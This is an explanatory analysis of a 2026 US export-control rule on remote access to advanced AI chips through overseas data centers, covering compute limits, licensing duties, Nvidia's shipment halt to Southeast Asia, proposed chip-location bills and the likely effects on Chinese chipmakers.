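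The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster. BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of nearly 16,000. At Nvidia's advertised speeds, a data center reaches the limit with about 760 H100s, 300 GB200s or 220 B300s.

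The 220 B300s would fill 28 servers, worth about $11 million at the price in RiCloud AI's lease. That lease covers 300 servers, more than ten times the limit, and the 32 racks that INF Tech rented in Jakarta are nearly eight times the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported training its 2024 V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which would be close to three times the limit. A small Chinese startup can therefore still rent chips for modest projects, but not enough to train a leading model.

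BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centers, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between two buildings that it runs as one system. A customer could still rent a little capacity from each of several unconnected companies, but that would be a poor way to train a large model because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products a user sees, and which BIS considers a smaller threat to national security. The exception could matter a great deal, because ByteDance and Alibaba, the best-known Chinese renters of chips in Southeast Asia, both run very large recommender systems. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night, and an operator that accepts a customer's word for what it is running would have trouble noticing the switch.

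### What exporters and data centers have to do

A company that ships chips has to investigate the data center's customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. It needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the chips will serve Chinese companies above the limit. BIS decides on these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for Chinese companies seeking the hardware itself, so it may approve some large rentals.

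The obligation continues after delivery. If a Malaysian data center starts with local customers and later rents most of its chips to a company in Shanghai, its owner or operator needs a license for the change. This applies even if the chips have changed owners since they left the United States.

Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which is strangely indirect wording for a legal deadline. One likely reason is that a data center continuing an old service is not exporting anything, and may not be making a new transfer either, so BIS has much more power over the data center's next order of chips than over the machines already there.

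That hold over Indosat is considerable, because the company's new venture with Nvidia will need many more chips than the 32 racks contain. Indosat's contracts for AI computing run for at least five years. If INF Tech is still a customer, Indosat has to apply for a license, end the service or risk its future supply.

The requirement for the five countries is simpler, since the exporter needs a license even if no Chinese company will use the chips. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The other part of the rule covers data centers in any foreign country that serve companies from countries under arms embargoes. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes it more narrowly, as covering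 data centers in the embargoed countries.

BIS also warned governments that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system.

### Why the rule stops at the US border

BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley. The new rule narrows the position. BIS still does not treat a login from Shanghai as an export, but it now controls the shipment of the chips, or a later change in their use, based on who will log in.

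The rule therefore does not cover data centers inside the United States. It requires a license only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and a server that stays in San Jose goes through none of these, even if every user is in Shenzhen. BIS's wording is confusing on this point, since its summary refers to "overseas" data centers and its background section to data centers "wherever located".

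Chinese organizations have used American clouds before. In August 2024, Reuters reported on procurement documents in which state-linked Chinese institutions sought access to restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud and its rivals. The November rule could send some customers back to the United States, since a company that loses its capacity in Malaysia can legally look for the same chips in California. This might improve security, because the operator would be within reach of American investigators, but Chinese companies would still have the computing power that BIS says it wants to deny them.

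BIS used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put the rule into effect without first asking for public comments. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027. A court challenge seems possible, because Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". If BIS treats some of those rentals as violations, operators will point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

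The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Agencies rarely say that others wrote their regulations, and it isn't clear whether BIS was sharing credit or responsibility. The Commerce Department had been working on such a rule for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which relied on two unnamed people, noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

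### A rush for capacity, then a halt in shipments

Chinese companies expected the restriction. On November 12, The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reported that some had contacted data centers abroad about reserving chips, and that a major Chinese cloud provider and smaller AI developers were considering doing the same. The report relies on three unnamed people and describes inquiries and internal talks, so "rush" may be a little strong. Companies that signed before the rule gained less than they hoped, because a large rental that began before it still needs a license by February.

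Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro passed this on to their customers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). This account also comes from unnamed sources, who told the Financial Times that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). Nobody has reported how long the halt will last.

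The halt seems to go further than the rule, which lets exporters keep supplying American companies in those countries if they file reports. Nvidia may have found it easier to stop everything than to sort the orders while Congress and prosecutors were examining its sales. Reports of the halt do not mention Brazil, the fifth country on BIS's list.

The halt's cost to Nvidia is hard to estimate. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026) mentions $104 billion of revenue through Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but that figure is a poor measure of sales in the region because many companies from elsewhere pay for their chips through Singapore. In February 2025, Singaporean minister Tan See Leng told parliament that chips physically delivered to the country made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Malaysia and Indonesia receive more chips, but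 surely nowhere near $104 billion worth a year.

CNBC reported on November 25 that companies had put an "unusually high" number of Nvidia chips up for sale since BIS announced the rule, including thousands of B300s. According to Deutscher's account of the report, the chips were apparently meant for data centers with Chinese customers. This is plausible, because an operator that ordered servers for a Chinese tenant may now be unable to use them as planned. Reselling them may also be difficult, because the license requirement covers sales within the five countries. An owner in Malaysia, for example, needs a license to sell to another Malaysian company. Chips still in a warehouse in Taiwan or California would be much easier to resell. The chips put up for sale may not have sold, and no one has published prices that would show whether the owners are taking losses.

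### The H200, which Nvidia could sell to China

Nvidia has also reportedly ended its sales of the H200 to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had made licenses for those sales easier to get. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what US customers receive. The Chinese recipient must also screen its users so that restricted organizations can't log in remotely. BIS was thus already concerned about remote access ten months before the November rule.

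The end of these sales, if it is final, should not be attributed to that rule. BIS's summary of the rule's main changes does not include a ban on the H200. Beijing had been blocking Chinese companies from importing the chip, and Nvidia had already excluded data center sales to China from its revenue forecast, so ending the sales would cost Nvidia little expected revenue. A later agreement between Washington and Beijing could reverse the decision.

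### Two bills, a promise and an idea

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to make sure that advanced chips can confirm their location, and to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted. Most proposals for location checks rely on timing. For example, a trusted computer in Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a cryptographic signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there could not reply in time.

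A chip that is switched off can't respond, so an inspector would have to find out whether someone has smuggled it or the building has only lost power. But the check is much harder to fool than a site visit, because a non-working replica has no signature.

The Remote Access Security Act would change the 2018 law to let the Commerce Department control remote access directly, without tying its rules to a shipment. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December, when John Moolenaar of the House committee on China was still urging Congress to pass export control legislation.

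Nvidia was the first to act on tracking, promising on November 30 to require overseas buyers to run software that reports where its chips are. This is a change from August 2025, when the company argued publicly against building kill switches and backdoors into chips, and Chinese regulators had summoned it over the possibility of tracking. So far this is only a promise, and its value will depend on what Nvidia does when a buyer removes the software or a server stops reporting.

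Limiting sales to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States would most directly address what CBS reported, but it is also the least developed remedy. BIS included no such limits in the November rule. Nvidia could set its own, for example by making a company's rank in its partner program depend on its ownership or on what it tells Nvidia about its customers.

### Three ways to use the same servers

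Suppose a California company with a parent in Shenzhen buys 300 B300 servers. It could use them in San Jose, lease them to someone else, or ship them to Malaysia. The table shows what each measure would do in each case if the bills were law.

| Measure | Uses them in San Jose | Leases them to a third party | Ships them to Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| November rule, remote access | Changes nothing | Changes nothing if they stay in California; abroad, requires a license if Chinese users exceed the limit | Requires a license if Chinese users exceed the limit |
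| November rule, five countries | Changes nothing | Requires a license if they go to one of the five, unless the recipient is exempt | Requires a license, unless the recipient is exempt |
| Chip Security Act | Probably changes nothing | Exposes their location if they go abroad | Exposes their location |
| Remote Access Security Act | Could require a license for users in China, if BIS wrote such a rule | Could require a license for Chinese users, if BIS wrote such a rule | Could require a license for Chinese users, if BIS wrote such a rule |
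| Nvidia's tracking software | Changes nothing | Exposes their location abroad, if the lessee has to run it | Exposes their location, if the recipient has to run it |
| Limits on sales to Chinese-owned US companies | Could require a license or block the purchase | Could block the purchase before any lease | Could block the purchase before any shipment |

The November rule changes the last column most, because Aivres now needs a license to sell to an unrelated Malaysian company, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. Read literally, the exemption for companies headquartered in the United States would cover a San Jose company that ships servers to its own Malaysian data center. But the company would still need a license under the older headquarters test, because its parent is in Shenzhen.

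RiCloud AI's lease to the whisky importer Agencia belongs in the middle column. If the servers go to Agencia's planned data center in Indonesia, RiCloud AI now needs a license, even if all the users are Indonesian banks, and would have to tell BIS who Agencia's customers are. If the servers stay in San Jose and Agencia rents them out over the internet, the November rule requires nothing, wherever its customers are.

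Only two of the measures could affect the first column. The Remote Access Security Act might cover engineers in Shenzhen who log in to a data center in San Jose, but Congress would have to pass it and BIS would have to write a rule for data centers in the United States. A limit on domestic sales would apply to the Chinese-owned company itself, but it would also stop the company from serving American customers with chips that never leave California, which is the least worrying of the three uses.

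Nvidia's promised tracking requirement also has a gap, because it covers overseas buyers and a San Jose company is a domestic one. If the company takes delivery in California and ships the servers to Malaysia a month later, the tracking helps only if Nvidia extends the requirement to servers that are later moved abroad. Nvidia could close this gap by requiring the software everywhere, though American customers might object.

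The location checks and the remote access controls address separate problems. Location checks would have found nothing wrong in Jakarta, where INF Tech's racks were where Indosat said they were. Remote access controls would have applied to INF Tech, but smugglers who already ignore one license requirement would probably ignore another.

### Would tighter rules help China's chipmakers?

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as an end to loopholes that China had exploited "for years". BIS calls the rule a logical extension of the existing controls, because a company that trains a model on rented chips gets the same model as one that owns the chips. It argues that such a model could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation, whatever the customer first intended.

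Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called for closer scrutiny of advanced chip exports to China, according to EconoTimes. Other experts told the site that Congress should strengthen enforcement. They have a good case, because BIS now expects exporters to know a data center's customers, and who owns those customers, in countries where BIS has few inspectors. A Chinese company could also set up an apparently independent business in Singapore to sign the rental contract, much as 7Road's overseas branch became Megaspeed. The Philippines, where Aolani plans to install some of its chips, is not among the five countries.

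Cloud providers have practical objections. Morrison Foerster advises them to consider commenting on the limit and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. An operator with several sites may have to keep its Chinese customers on separate machines, and it bears the risk if a customer conceals its parent. Indosat's chief executive had earlier said he would serve any foreign customer that cleared all the regulations, which now include American ones.

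Southeast Asian governments have tried to show that they can police the trade themselves. Malaysia began requiring a permit in July 2025 for the export or transshipment of American AI chips, and Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed. BIS put both countries on its list anyway. They have a reasonable complaint, since data centers that serve only local customers now have to wait for US approval. But Malaysia's permits apply to chips leaving the country, so they didn't restrict Chinese companies from renting chips inside it.

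Nvidia's main argument against restrictions is that if Chinese companies can neither buy nor rent its chips, they will have to buy Chinese ones instead, and the extra revenue will help Chinese chipmakers improve. This argument has some merit. Inspur already builds servers around Chinese chips, and Alibaba plans to mass-produce its own new chip, the Zhenwu V900, in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes.

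But a chip that is nearly ready for mass production must have been in development long before the November 2026 rule, while Alibaba could still rent from Megaspeed. The rule can't have caused the project, though earlier controls may have encouraged it. The Chinese government has also kept Chinese companies from buying the H200 when the US would have allowed it, so it evidently wants domestic chips even when American ones are available. Renting let Chinese AI developers avoid choosing between the two, and the rule makes renting harder.

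How much the rule speeds up Chinese chipmaking depends on whether the chipmakers lack customers or factories. If they already sell everything they can make, new demand will raise their prices well before it raises their output. In the same rule, BIS also tightened the checks on chips that factories outside China make for designers in restricted countries, so the designers will find it harder to make up for a shortage at home by manufacturing abroad. Nvidia's argument is most convincing over several years, because the extra money could pay for new factories. In the meantime, Chinese AI developers will probably have less computing power than they would have had by renting.
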